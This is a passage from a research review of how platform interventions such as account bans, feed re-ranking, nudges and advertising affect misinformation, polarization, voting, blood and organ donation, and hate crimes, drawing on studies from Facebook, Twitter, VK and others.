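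The change was also small, removing about three of the 250 posts a Facebook participant saw each day, and Meta's emergency election measures were already reducing such material in everyone's feed. A platform could not easily remove much more for the typical user, who sees little of it. Meta could no longer repeat the experiment in the United States, because it stopped using outside fact-checkers there in April 2025 and so no longer has their list of repeat offenders.

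### Banning accounts

Bans affect everyone on a platform, so researchers usually can't assign them at random. The largest ban they have studied followed the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Within days, Twitter suspended President Trump and about 70,000 accounts that spread misinformation.

McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, studied a panel of American users who had posted links during the election. According to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*, Twitter banned 1,361 of the panel's 599,686 users between 8 and 12 January. Those users had posted 4.35% of the content and 24.13% of the misinformation. If both percentages refer to the panel's own posts, the average banned user had posted about 20 times as much as the average other user, and each post was about 7 times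 as likely to contain misinformation, which makes about 140 times as much misinformation per person.

Misinformation on Twitter fell sharply after the platform banned accounts following the January 6th insurrection at the US Capitol. Users who had followed the banned accounts also retweeted less of it. Some of that drop was automatic, because nobody can retweet a banned account. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*, add that other people who regularly spread false claims, such as followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory, left Twitter by choice.

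McCabe and colleagues could not reliably estimate how much of the fall the bans caused. The riot, the bans and heavy news coverage came within a few days of each other, and some users may have stopped repeating claims of a stolen election because the riot had shocked them.

One way to deal with this problem is to look at another platform whose users followed the same news. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) tracked 1,778 Twitter accounts of people who had answered a political survey, and matched them with similar accounts on Reddit. It estimated how far left or right users leaned each day from the news sites they linked to. Immediately after the bans, the Twitter users became more extreme, by about the ideological distance between *The Washington Post* and *HuffPost*. Over the following year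 they drifted back towards the centre. On Reddit, extremity fell immediately and the long-term trend did not change.

The bans may therefore have angered people at first and calmed Twitter later. But conservative accounts were more likely to have become inactive by April 2022, so part of the later change may reflect which accounts were still active. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* also found that content from the community that included Trump's account fell steeply after the bans, but that this fall later partly reversed.

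### What a ban does to the audience

*Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) examines six operations, in each of which Meta removed several hundred core members of a hate organization from Facebook at once. The study sampled 26,359 people from those members' audiences, meaning people who had recently interacted with them or seen more than four of their posts. Because the removals happened at different times, the study could compare each audience with the audiences of organizations that Meta had not yet removed. This comparison is fairly convincing because the dates depended on when investigators finished gathering evidence, not on how the audience was behaving.

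Before the removals, the average audience member saw 4.9 hateful posts a day. Afterward, that number fell by nearly half a post, or about 10%. It still fell when the researchers left out everything the removed members had written, so people were also seeing less hate from others. Audience members also wrote slightly fewer hateful comments, but they wrote fewer comments overall and the hateful share stayed the same, so this is weak evidence that the average person had become more polite.

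The averages combine opposite responses. After the organization was removed, people who had seen little of it saw and wrote less hateful material, while the quarter who had seen the most saw and wrote more and interacted more with one another. This backlash was short. When Thomas and Wahedi followed people for 73 days and added a comparison group of similar users from outside the audiences, even the most exposed group ended up seeing and writing less hate than they otherwise would have. A researcher who looked only at loyal supporters for a few weeks would have concluded that the bans had failed.

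Thomas and Wahedi both worked at Meta, and they used Meta's own classifier to identify hateful posts. Six operations are also a small sample to generalize from. They argue that hate organizations make hateful language seem normal to their sympathizers, who then start to use it. Their results fit that account, but they measured only what people saw and did, not what people considered normal.

### Do penalties discourage other users?

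A ban might also deter people who have not yet broken the rules. In *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn (2026) studied Twitter's policies using a theory from criminology that a penalty deters people if they expect it to be severe, certain and quick. They compared three kinds of measure over a decade of health misinformation, much of it about cancer: removing posts and accounts, reducing their visibility, and attaching information such as labels.

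Most of Twitter's measures reduced the number and activity of bots (automated accounts) for years, but the researchers found no clear lasting effect on human users. Someone who runs bots probably gives up when the accounts cost more to replace than they earn, but a person who sincerely believes in a herbal cancer cure has reasons to keep posting about it. Quietly demoting that person's posts is even less likely to deter them, since people can't fear a penalty they don't know about. It is hard to attribute the results to any single measure because Twitter introduced them one after another across the whole platform, starting with removals in 2017 and reductions in visibility in 2018.

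### Where banned users go

A fall on one platform could be offset by a rise on another. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who studies content moderation, told Miller and Hendrix that this might have happened after the Twitter bans, although he considered the study of the bans strong. He had already tested for this effect using Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, which was offline from 11 January to 25 February 2021 after Amazon stopped hosting it.

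*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) compared 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe sites, using data from panels of people who let the Nielsen Company track their computers or phones. After Parler was deplatformed, the chance that a Parler user visited it on a given day fell by 7.4 percentage points on computers and 17.6 on phones. The chance of visiting other fringe sites, such as Gab and Rumble, rose by 10.9 and 15.9 points. Activity across all fringe sites, including Parler, did not fall significantly.

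The samples were small, and the estimates are uncertain by 5 or 6 points either way, so a modest fall could have gone undetected. Parler's users had also lost a whole platform of like-minded people, and several similar platforms were still running. Someone banned from Twitter loses an audience of people who had not gone looking for extreme politics, which is harder to replace.

Banned public figures do seem to lose most of that wider audience. Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming reduces overall attention to online figures* describes a study of 101 influencers. A year after a ban, attention to them had fallen by 64% on Google and 43% on Wikipedia. These measures would miss devoted fans who follow someone to a private channel, but they capture the casual curiosity that brings in new supporters.

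Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023) found in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* that conspiracy communities hold together better than other groups after being banned from a platform. Banned material can also return through links. Buntain and Snegovaya cite a study by Childs and colleagues in which extreme YouTube creators kept their videos on BitChute, a permissive site, and ordinary Twitter users shared links to them.

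### Changing whom people follow

People can keep following an account after they stop using the feed that prompted them to follow it, as seems to have happened on X. Several researchers have deliberately tried to produce lasting changes of this kind.

In a study published in 2021, Ro'ee Levy randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative outlets. News from the other side slightly warmed their feelings towards the opposing party, but Levy found no evidence that it changed their political opinions. Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from outlets they disagreed with, even after they had subscribed. Nyhan and colleagues also showed people more posts from the other side but found no such warming. Most of those extra posts had nothing to do with politics, whereas Levy's participants chose to receive news.

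Persuading people to follow an account is the harder step. *Incentivizing News Consumption on Social Media Platforms Using Large Language Models* (Askari, Chhabra and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in early 2023 with 28,457 American Twitter users who posted about sport, entertainment or lifestyle. For two weeks, 28 automated accounts with human names and photographs replied to some of these users, at most once a day. A reply to a tweet about a baseball pitcher might call him the best in the league, then link to a reliable newspaper's sports pages and suggest following the paper. GPT-2, a primitive language model by today's standards, wrote the conversational part.

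People who got the replies followed slightly more news accounts than those who did not. People who got them from accounts with female names also liked more news posts. The replies did not lead people to share more news or post more about politics. Most of the gains were among people who already tweeted about politics. The researchers had reliable data on follows for only 11,254 of the users, because Twitter's data service returned incomplete lists before the experiment.

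Advertisements had even less effect. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (Kurek, Budak and colleagues, 2025) tested them on X users who followed any of five prominent spreaders of health misinformation. The 28,582 advertisements shown in February 2025 asked these users to follow either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, or Those Nerdy Girls, a team of scientists who explain health research. About 1% led to a click. The most successful version urged readers to break out of their information bubble and follow the CDC, and 1.56% of those who saw it clicked.

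Those Nerdy Girls shared their follower list, which showed that about 14,500 advertisements brought in three new followers, at well over $100 per follower. The CDC declined to share its list, so the advertisements for it may have done slightly better, but no more than 178 people clicked on them, and clicking was only the first of two steps to following the account.

X's ranked feed led to far more new follows than Kurek and colleagues' advertisements, but the comparison is rough because feed users saw seven weeks of posts, while the people Kurek and colleagues targeted usually saw a single advertisement. Feed users could also get used to an account before following it, whereas people who saw the advertisement would have had to trust a stranger, often one whom the accounts they followed had taught them to distrust.

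### Why audiences change more easily than opinions

Nyhan and colleagues found that demoting like-minded sources affected exposure most, engagement less and attitudes least. The demotion reduced exposure to those sources by 0.77 SD, clicks and likes on them by 0.24 SD, and comments and reshares by 0.12 SD. Almost all the attitude measures moved by 0.03 SD or less.

Exposure changes most because the platform controls it directly. Some of the change in behaviour is automatic, since people can't comment on a post they never see. Opinions also depend on television, friends, family and what people already believe. The average participant saw only about 36 political posts a day. If 55% of those came from the participant's own side, as for a typical Facebook user, cutting own-side posts by a third would remove only six or seven a day.

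The people who see the most extreme or unreliable material are often the least open to changing their minds. In a review of misinformation research, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues describe them as a narrow fringe with strong reasons to look for it. Magdalena Wojcieszak, who worked on both Facebook demotion experiments, says in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media* that people who encounter untrustworthy sources already hold strong views and may seek out material that confirms them. Removing that material for three months takes away some reinforcement but gives them no reason to think differently.

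Short experiments can't show whether small effects on beliefs add up over years. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, studied two large panels of Americans whose internet use had been tracked, one during the 2020 election and one during the pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in the ability to tell true claims from false. This makes a large hidden effect on the average person less likely, but the study looked at social media use as a whole and provides little evidence about the few people who see mostly unreliable sources.

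The contrast between behaviour and attitudes also arises partly because the studies measured different things. The Facebook demotion experiments surveyed people's opinions. The studies of bans on Twitter and Facebook counted posts, links and views but did not measure what the audiences believed, so nobody knows whether a ban changes attitudes more than a demotion does. Nyhan and colleagues' experiment also shows that behaviour does not always follow exposure. Participants saw less content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation, and clicked on or liked less of it, but they did not comment on or reshare it detectably less often.

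Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking matters even when it doesn't change readers' beliefs, because people who post learn from it which messages spread, and this gradually changes what is available to read. The paper doesn't test this argument, and the demotion experiments involved too few users to give any source a reason to post differently. Banning a source, or demoting it for everybody, does change the incentives for posting. A person can also stop posting insults because the accounts that made them routine are gone, without thinking any better of the people he used to insult.

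## Do changes in what spreads online alter what people do offline?

Official records of votes, blood donations and infections let researchers check what people did offline without relying on self-reports. Few experiments on ranking and friction used such records. Most studies that measured offline behavior instead compared cities with different levels of access to a social network, paid people to leave one, or showed one kind of message to millions of users.

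People who leave Facebook lose its ranking, groups, reminders and friends' photos all at once, so the effect of leaving can't show what any one of them did. Suppose the site's reminders bring 1% of its users to the polls and its videos keep another 1% at home. Leaving would not change overall turnout, but removing either feature alone would. A change to a platform's design could therefore have a larger effect than leaving the platform.

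### A reminder to vote

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook put a message at the top of the feed for nearly every adult American who opened the site. It encouraged people to vote, linked to a list of polling places, showed a count of users who had reported voting, and offered an "I Voted" button. Most people also saw up to six photos of friends who had clicked the button. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) randomly withheld the photos from one small group and the whole message from another. They then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

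| What people saw | People in the group | Change in turnout, in percentage points (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 613,096 | – |
| Message, counter and button | 611,044 | 0.00 (−0.55 to 0.55) |
| The same, with friends' photos | 60,055,176 | +0.39 (0.06 to 0.72) |

Both messages included the counter showing that millions of strangers had voted, but only the group that also saw friends' faces voted more. This suggests that people learn what is normal more from those they know than from a large total. The result for the plain message is imprecise, but comparing the two messages directly also gives a difference of 0.39 points.

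Measuring the effect by clicks on the button would have exaggerated it. People who saw the photos were 2.08 percentage points more likely to click "I Voted" than people who saw the plain message, about five times the difference in actual votes. Most of the extra clicks probably came from people who would have voted anyway or who hadn't voted at all.

The message also seems to have spread from person to person. A person's chance of voting rose by 0.224 percentage points for each close friend who got the version with photos. Bond and colleagues defined close friends as those who interacted most on the site, and found no sign that other Facebook friends affected turnout. They estimate that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and 280,000 through close friends, or about 0.14% of the voting-age population in total.

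The second figure is much less certain than the first. It implies that having two close friends who saw the message increased turnout more (0.45 points) than seeing it oneself (0.39 points). This is possible if the friends talked about voting in person, but the estimate per friend was only just outside the range expected from chance alone.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, this time testing the banner at the top of the page separately from feed stories reporting that a friend had voted. Facebook inserted these stories among people's ordinary posts, which is the closest this work comes to changing a feed's content. Together, the banner and the stories raised turnout by 0.24 points (0.03 to 0.44) after adjusting for who had voted in 2010. Without that adjustment, the estimate was 0.17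 points and the true effect could have been zero.

Neither the banner nor the stories alone had a detectable effect on the people who got them. Only the banner affected close friends, raising their turnout by about 0.10 points for each friend who got it, less than half the 2010 estimate. The stories had no voting button or link to polling places, so their weaker effect may have had nothing to do with their position in the feed.

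### What changed when people left

In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, part of Meta's election project, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of access to the two platforms. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to deactivate their accounts for money. A random 27% got $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before election day, and the rest got $25 to stay off for only the first week. Over the remaining five weeks, the first group's daily use was about 83% lower than the second group's.

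Leaving either platform had no significant effect on turnout in either self-reports or official voting records. The researchers could rule out changes in reported turnout larger than about 1.6 points in either direction. That limit is about four times the 0.39-point effect of the 2010 message, so the experiment would probably have missed an effect that small. If three-quarters of people vote, a simple comparison would need nearly 200,000 people per group to detect it reliably, but the Facebook experiment had about 5,400 in its smaller group. Meta's chronological feed had no detectable effect on turnout either, though that experiment could also have missed a small effect.

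Political participation fell by 0.167 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.090 SD among those who left Instagram. Most of the drop was in posting about politics and signing petitions online, which people naturally do less when away from a platform.

People who left Facebook also knew less about recent news, by 0.098 SD. They may have become slightly better at telling true claims from false ones that were circulating (0.042 SD), though this result wasn't significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. The two changes partly cancelled out in the combined knowledge score, which hardly moved, so anyone who saw only that score would conclude that Facebook has almost no effect on what people know.

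Few participants replaced Facebook with news. Among those who let the researchers track their phones, people who had left Facebook spent about one extra minute a day on news apps and about ten extra minutes on other social media. The others spent 43 minutes a day on Facebook.

Affective polarization fell by about 0.03 SD on both platforms, but this change was also not significant by the researchers' standard. Stray and colleagues' five rankers reduced polarization by about as much while people kept using their feeds. The two teams used different indexes and both estimates are uncertain, but there is no sign that five weeks off the platforms reduced polarization more than re-ranking did.

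The results apply to the kind of person who will give up Facebook for $150 while their friends stay on the site.

### Giving organs and blood

On 1 May 2012, Facebook began letting members add "Organ Donor" to their profiles to encourage donation. Anyone who did got a link to their state's official registry, and Facebook told their friends about the new status. *Social media and organ donor registration* (2013) reported 13,054 new online registrations that day, compared with 616 on a normal day. Registrations ranged from about 7 times the usual number in Michigan to 109 times in Georgia.

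Registrations then dropped, but 12 days later they were still at twice the normal rate, according to Disabled World. If they never fell below that rate, the change brought in at least 20,000 extra registrations in 13 days. Around 100 million Americans had already registered, so the huge jump in the daily rate added about one donor for every 5,000 on the lists.

The study compared registrations before and after the launch, without a group of users who lacked the feature. Registrations at motor vehicle offices didn't rise, which makes a general surge of interest in organ donation a less likely explanation. But news coverage of the launch may have sent some people straight to the online registries. The feature also combined two possible causes: the link reduced friction by making registration easier, and the profile status showed people that their friends had signed up. We can't tell from the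 data which of these led people to register.

Facebook later added a tool that connects users to nearby places to give blood. Harrell and colleagues compared areas that got the tool at different times and estimated that it increased donations by 4.0% and first-time donations by 18.9%. This method accounts better for national trends, but the estimates would be too high if Facebook had started with areas where donations were already rising faster.

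*Boosting Blood Donations Through Facebook Engagement* (Ramondt, Kerkhof and Merz, 2025) describes the Harrell study and also reports its own experiment. The researchers recruited 1,891 people who had just registered as blood donors in the Netherlands and asked a random half to follow the national blood bank's Facebook page. The page carries about four posts a week, such as patients' stories and explanations of how the blood bank works. The experiment therefore changed the page's reach among people who were already willing to give blood.

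Over the next year, the blood bank's registry showed 17% more donations from the group asked to follow the page. Their odds of making a first donation were 32% higher. In the Netherlands, about 63% of newly registered donors go on to give blood. If the control group donated at that rate, about 69% of those asked to follow the page gave blood. Their attitudes towards donation and the blood bank didn't change detectably.

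Ramondt and colleagues also tracked 415 new donors who had followed the page before the study began. These people gave no more than the control group, which is puzzling if the posts themselves encourage donation. They may have differed from the others in some way, or the posts may have lost their effect on long-time followers. Being asked to follow the page straight after signing up may also have worked as a reminder or a small commitment. A group asked to do something unrelated to blood donation would help separate these explanations.

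### Messages from doctors and celebrities

In late 2020, American health officials feared that holiday travel would spread Covid-19. *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel* (Breza, Stanford and colleagues, 2021) tested 20-second videos that doctors and nurses recorded on their phones, asking people to stay at home. The researchers paid to extend the videos' reach by running them as Facebook advertisements. They randomly divided 820 counties into two groups and ran the advertisements in three-quarters of the zip codes in one group and a quarter of those in the other. The videos reached nearly 12 million people before Thanksgiving and 23 million before Christmas.

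Facebook's location data showed that in the three days before each holiday, people in the counties with heavier advertising cut the distance they travelled by about 1 percentage point more than people in the other counties, relative to February 2020 (0.4 to 1.6). Both groups of counties saw some advertisements, so advertising to a whole county might have about twice this effect. The share of people who left home on the holiday itself didn't change.

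The Thanksgiving video told viewers that "the best way to show your love is to stay home", which is an injunctive message. In the Christmas version, the clinicians added that they were staying home themselves. The two campaigns had about the same effect on travel, although the Christmas one reached twice as many people.

In the two weeks starting five days after each holiday, zip codes with advertisements recorded 3.5% fewer new infections than those without (plausible range 0.7% to 6.2%). Breza and colleagues compared zip codes within the same county, and the two groups had similar infection rates beforehand. Infections cross zip code boundaries, so the true effect could be larger than the estimate.

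The true effect may also be smaller than the estimate. People watched at least three seconds of a video in only about one showing in eight, and at least fifteen seconds in fewer than 2%. That is very little viewing to have caused a 3.5% fall in infections. Case counts also depend on who gets tested. If people who had stayed at home were less likely to seek a test, recorded cases would fall by more than infections did.

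Before the Christmas campaign, the researchers dropped 60 rural, strongly Republican counties because they worried about a backlash. Among the counties they studied, they found no significant difference between Republican and Democratic ones, but the results can't rule out a backlash in the counties they left out.

*Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in Indonesia that promoted childhood vaccination through 46 celebrities and organizations with a total of more than 11 million Twitter followers. The celebrities let the researchers post from their accounts, using a bank of 550 tweets that the health ministry had approved. The researchers randomly chose which celebrities would tweet in July and August 2015 and which in November, and telephoned 2,441 followers between the two rounds. Twitter's feed was strictly chronological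 at the time, so ranking couldn't affect who saw the tweets.

Fifteen extra tweets in a person's feed raised the share who had heard of the campaign's hashtag from about 8% to 9%, and raised the share who said a friend had recently vaccinated a child from about 35% to 41%. The researchers found no effect on whether people vaccinated their own children, but they could not rule out a substantial one because too few respondents had young enough children.

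The evidence of more vaccinations is therefore second-hand. People who saw the tweets may talk more about vaccines and so hear about vaccinations that would have happened anyway. Even this would change a descriptive norm, since they would come to believe that more of their friends vaccinate. The results are also statistically fragile because the researchers could randomize only 46 accounts. When they reshuffled which celebrities had tweeted first, a rise as large as the one among friends appeared by chance about 7 times in 100, and one as large as that among neighbours appeared 13 times in 100.

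The experiment also tested whether people respond differently to a message when they can see that a celebrity shared it. A retweet showed who wrote the original and who had just passed it on, but nobody in between. A celebrity's followers' followers therefore saw her name if she wrote the tweet, but not if she retweeted a student's message. They were 72% more likely to like or retweet the message when her name was visible, so a platform can change how far a message spreads by choosing which names to display with it. Adding a medical source cut retweets by 27%.

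### Online hostility and attacks on minorities

Researchers can't ethically show random groups of people calls to violence and count the attacks that follow, so the evidence on harmful conduct comes from chance differences in when and where people were exposed to such content.

*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) compared otherwise similar German municipalities with different levels of social media use. When anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook rose, attacks on refugees rose more in the places with more users. Suppose heavy-use and light-use towns each have 10 attacks in a quiet month. In a month full of anti-refugee posts, the light-use towns have 12 and the heavy-use towns have 15. The news affects both groups, so only the extra three attacks would be evidence about Facebook.

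The extra attacks could still have another cause, because people in heavy-use towns might react more strongly to any news about refugees. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at major Facebook and internet outages, whose timing has nothing to do with refugees. In a 2019 draft, they reported that the outages eliminated the link between social media and attacks. The link was also weaker when other big news stories distracted people, and posts on subjects other than refugees showed no link to attacks.

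The outages are good evidence that Facebook played a part, but they remove access to everything on the site, so they can't show whether attackers were responding to the feed's ranking, responding to reshared posts or making plans in private messages. An internet outage also cuts people off from news sites and other ways of organizing.

Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019), in *Social Media and Xenophobia*, point out that attackers may choose days when hostile posts are common, in which case Facebook would change when attacks happen but not how many there are. To look for a lasting effect, they studied Russian cities over several years. Pavel Durov launched the social network VK in 2006 as a student at Saint Petersburg State University, and at first people could join only by invitation through a student forum. VK spread sooner in cities that happened to have sent more students to the university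 during Durov's years there, because those students' friends and relatives signed up early.

The researchers used this accident to estimate the effect of VK on hate crimes from 2007 to 2015. A 10% increase in VK use raised hate crimes by 21.7% in the cities where Rodina, an openly xenophobic party, had done best in 2003, before VK existed. In cities where Rodina had very little support, VK had no effect. The increase was stronger for crimes committed by groups, which suggests that VK helped people who already held xenophobic views find one another.

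The method works only if the chance surplus of students affected hate crime solely through VK. Some cities have long-standing ties to the university, so the researchers also controlled for how many students each city had sent several years earlier and later. The crime figures come from an independent organization, SOVA, which may have heard about more attacks in cities where more people were online. If better reporting explained the result, the count should also have risen in cities with little nationalism, but those cities may have had too few attacks for a rise to show.

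Bursztyn and colleagues also tried to measure what people privately thought. In 2018 they surveyed more than 4,000 people in 124 cities using a list experiment. One random group sees a list of harmless statements and says only how many they agree with. Another sees the same list plus the statement "I feel annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities." If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 1.9, about 40% of people agree with the added statement, and the survey can estimate this without anyone having to say so directly.

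With this method, a 10% increase in VK use raised agreement with the hostile statement by 9.5%, but when the researchers asked directly, VK had no significant effect on answers. They conclude that VK made more people xenophobic but also made it more embarrassing to say so. Counting openly hostile statements would therefore have missed the change in attitudes, whereas counting clicks on "I Voted" exaggerated the change in voting.

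VK seems to have increased violence mainly where many people were already close to acting, and the Dutch blood bank's page likewise worked on people who had already registered. This limits what we can conclude from the Russian study about feed ranking, account reach and sharing friction. For example, re-ranking a feed to show less hostility might do little to stop a few nationalists in one city from meeting in an online group.

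Offline behavior may depend on what prominent users post as well as on access to social media. Bursztyn and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Müller and Schwarz found that anti-Muslim hate crimes rose in American counties with many Twitter users, but only after Donald Trump began his presidential campaign. Those counties had Twitter before the campaign too, so access alone can't explain the timing.

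Among these studies of violence, only research on Germany's Network Enforcement Act tested something platforms control directly. The 2017 law required large social media companies to remove hateful posts, which reduces a post's reach to zero. Jiménez Durán and colleagues, cited by Bursztyn and colleagues, found that the law made posts less toxic and reduced hate crimes.

The law applied to the whole country, so a later fall in attacks could also have come from other changes, such as fewer refugees arriving. Researchers have to compare people or places that the law affected more with those it affected less, and assume that attacks would otherwise have followed the same trend in both. Passing the law also made parliament's disapproval of such posts public, which may have discouraged some people regardless of what the platforms removed, so a company that quietly deleted the same posts might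 reduce attacks less.

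## Would changing a whole platform do more than the experiments show?

Most of the ranking experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people scattered across a network of many millions, so those people's friends and the accounts they followed had little reason to post differently. When a company changes its ranking for everyone, the people who write the posts may also change what they post. Stray and colleagues suggest that a platform-wide change would have a larger effect than their experiment because friends influence one another and people who post for an audience respond to incentives.

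### Why the effect could grow or shrink

As an illustration, suppose that a calmer feed warms a person's feelings towards the other party by 1.5 points, and that 30% of any such change passes on to friends through the milder posts the person writes. If everyone's feed changes, each person gains 1.5 points directly, 0.45 from friends' milder posts, 0.135 from the effect of the friends' friends, and so on. The rounds add up in the same way as the views in a cascade:

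$$1.5 + 0.45 + 0.135 + \dots = \frac{1.5}{1-0.3} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}$$

The total depends heavily on the invented 30% figure. If people passed on 10% of a change, the total would be about 1.7 points, and if they passed on 60% it would be 3.75. Nobody has measured how much political feeling people pass on, but the experiments that hid toxic posts give a rough idea for behaviour. People who saw 73% less toxicity in their browsers wrote posts that were 25% to 30% less toxic, so they passed on somewhat more than a third of the change, while Nextdoor's users passed on almost nothing.

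People who write for an audience could add to the effect of a platform-wide change. An experiment might include only ten of an account's million followers, and the owner would never notice if those ten stopped seeing the angry posts, but would notice within a day if all million did. Duration matters too, because a person who joins a platform at 15 may learn its norms over a decade, while the longest ranking experiment lasted six months.

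Other responses would shrink the effect. Some people would move to platforms that still had the old kind of feed, just as participants in the chronological-feed experiment spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. In the illustration, if people moved 30% of their use elsewhere and the effect fell in proportion, the 2.1 points would drop back to 1.5. Writers would also adapt to the new ranking. If it rewarded compassionate wording, it would encourage them to add such wording to the same insults, much as some Twitter users responded to the prompt about harmful replies by putting asterisks in their swear words. A new feed may also affect people less once they are used to it.

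### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook changed its feed ranking for everybody in January 2018. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that the feed would favour posts from friends and family and posts likely to start conversations. He warned that Pages whose posts drew few comments or reactions could lose the most reach, and said Facebook would keep demoting "engagement bait", or posts that goad people into commenting.

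Facebook called its new goal "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* report based on leaked internal documents, describes the points Facebook used to measure it. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30, whether it thanked the person who posted or abused them.

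Facebook said publicly that it made the change because talking to friends is better for people than passively watching videos. According to the documents, it also had a business reason, because comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017. By the company's own measures, the change partly worked. Time on the site fell, as Facebook had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. One memo reported that people considered posts from close friends more meaningful. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

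Publishers and politicians then adapted to the new ranking. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". A BuzzFeed list of things that white people are guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many attacking the list or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care struggled. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported on political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid them but "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

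If those accounts are right, the later experiments miss part of ranking's effect, because switching off ranking for one person can't undo how it has already shaped the posts. A follower of the Polish party who switched to a chronological feed would still have seen 80 negative posts in every 100, because the party was writing for everyone else's ranked feed.

Facebook's researchers also traced some of the trouble to a boost for posts that people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made this change in spring 2020. These tests are stronger evidence than the parties' complaints, but they concern false content more than hostility.

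### Facebook's reply, and the limits of leaks

Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotations and said that Facebook can reasonably reject a researcher's proposal if its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. In a statement published in CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report, "The Facebook Whistleblower"*, the company said that polarization in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed and had fallen in some countries as Facebook use rose. In an internal memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, Facebook conceded that the ranking change made people more likely to see posts by a "rogue uncle" with extreme views, but argued that one platform's ranking can't explain polarization across a whole society.

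That is a reasonable answer to the claim that Facebook is the main cause of American polarization. The Polish party made a narrower claim, that it wrote more negative posts because the ranking rewarded them. The history of American polarization has little bearing on that claim.

The leaked evidence has other weaknesses. The public saw only the documents that a former employee copied and journalists quoted, and other internal research may have reached the opposite conclusion. The 80% figure is one unnamed team's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party that attacks its opponents has an interest in blaming an algorithm. BuzzFeed also had a grievance, since its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. None of these sources had a comparison group. Insults and threats on Spanish political Facebook pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence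 in autumn 2017, before the ranking changed.

### What outsiders measured

Researchers outside the company have used public posts to look for effects of the 2018 change. *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) examined more than a thousand local party Pages. In the first half of 2019, shares of Republican posts doubled relative to shares of Democratic posts, although the Democrats posted more often. The rise happened only on Facebook. But it began near the end of 2018, many months after Mosseri's announcement, and the researchers say only that the ranking change could have caused it.

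In a larger study, *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) examined what people's chosen sources published. They obtained lists of the public Pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, sampled a tenth of those Pages and groups, and collected 193 million of their posts from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a statistical model to the trend before 2018 to forecast what would have happened without the change. The political share of posts was 15.5% above the forecast in the first year and 22.1% above it by the fourth, while the number of political posts stayed within 1% of the forecast.

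These sources must therefore have published fewer non-political posts. Political posts made up about 18% of the total over the whole period. If the sources would otherwise have published 18 political and 82 non-political posts, a 15.5% rise in the political share with no extra political posts means the 82 fell to about 69.

Zaman and colleagues conclude that the new ranking filtered out non-political posts, but they counted what Pages and groups published, whether or not Facebook showed it to anyone, so filtering wouldn't change their count. It seems more likely that Pages about cooking or pets posted less once fewer people saw their work. An experiment on scattered readers couldn't detect such a response by writers. The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate depends on a four-year forecast from 2018, a period that included a pandemic and a presidential election. Zaman and colleagues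 treat their results as showing the effect's direction more than its exact size.

Writers don't always respond, however. Facebook began demoting political and news posts in 2021. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) followed 40 American news organizations, using reactions such as likes as a stand-in for views. Reactions to their posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to 21 Pages for shops, sports leagues and entertainment companies rose by 78%. The news organizations did not cut back on posting, and many posted more. Meta ended the policy in January 2025, and reactions to news rose again, especially for low-quality outlets.

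The two changes may have affected writers differently because publishers had different ways to win back readers. In 2018 a publisher could do so by writing posts that started arguments. From 2021 Facebook demoted news as a category, so a change of tone would have helped less, and posting a link takes a newsroom almost no effort.

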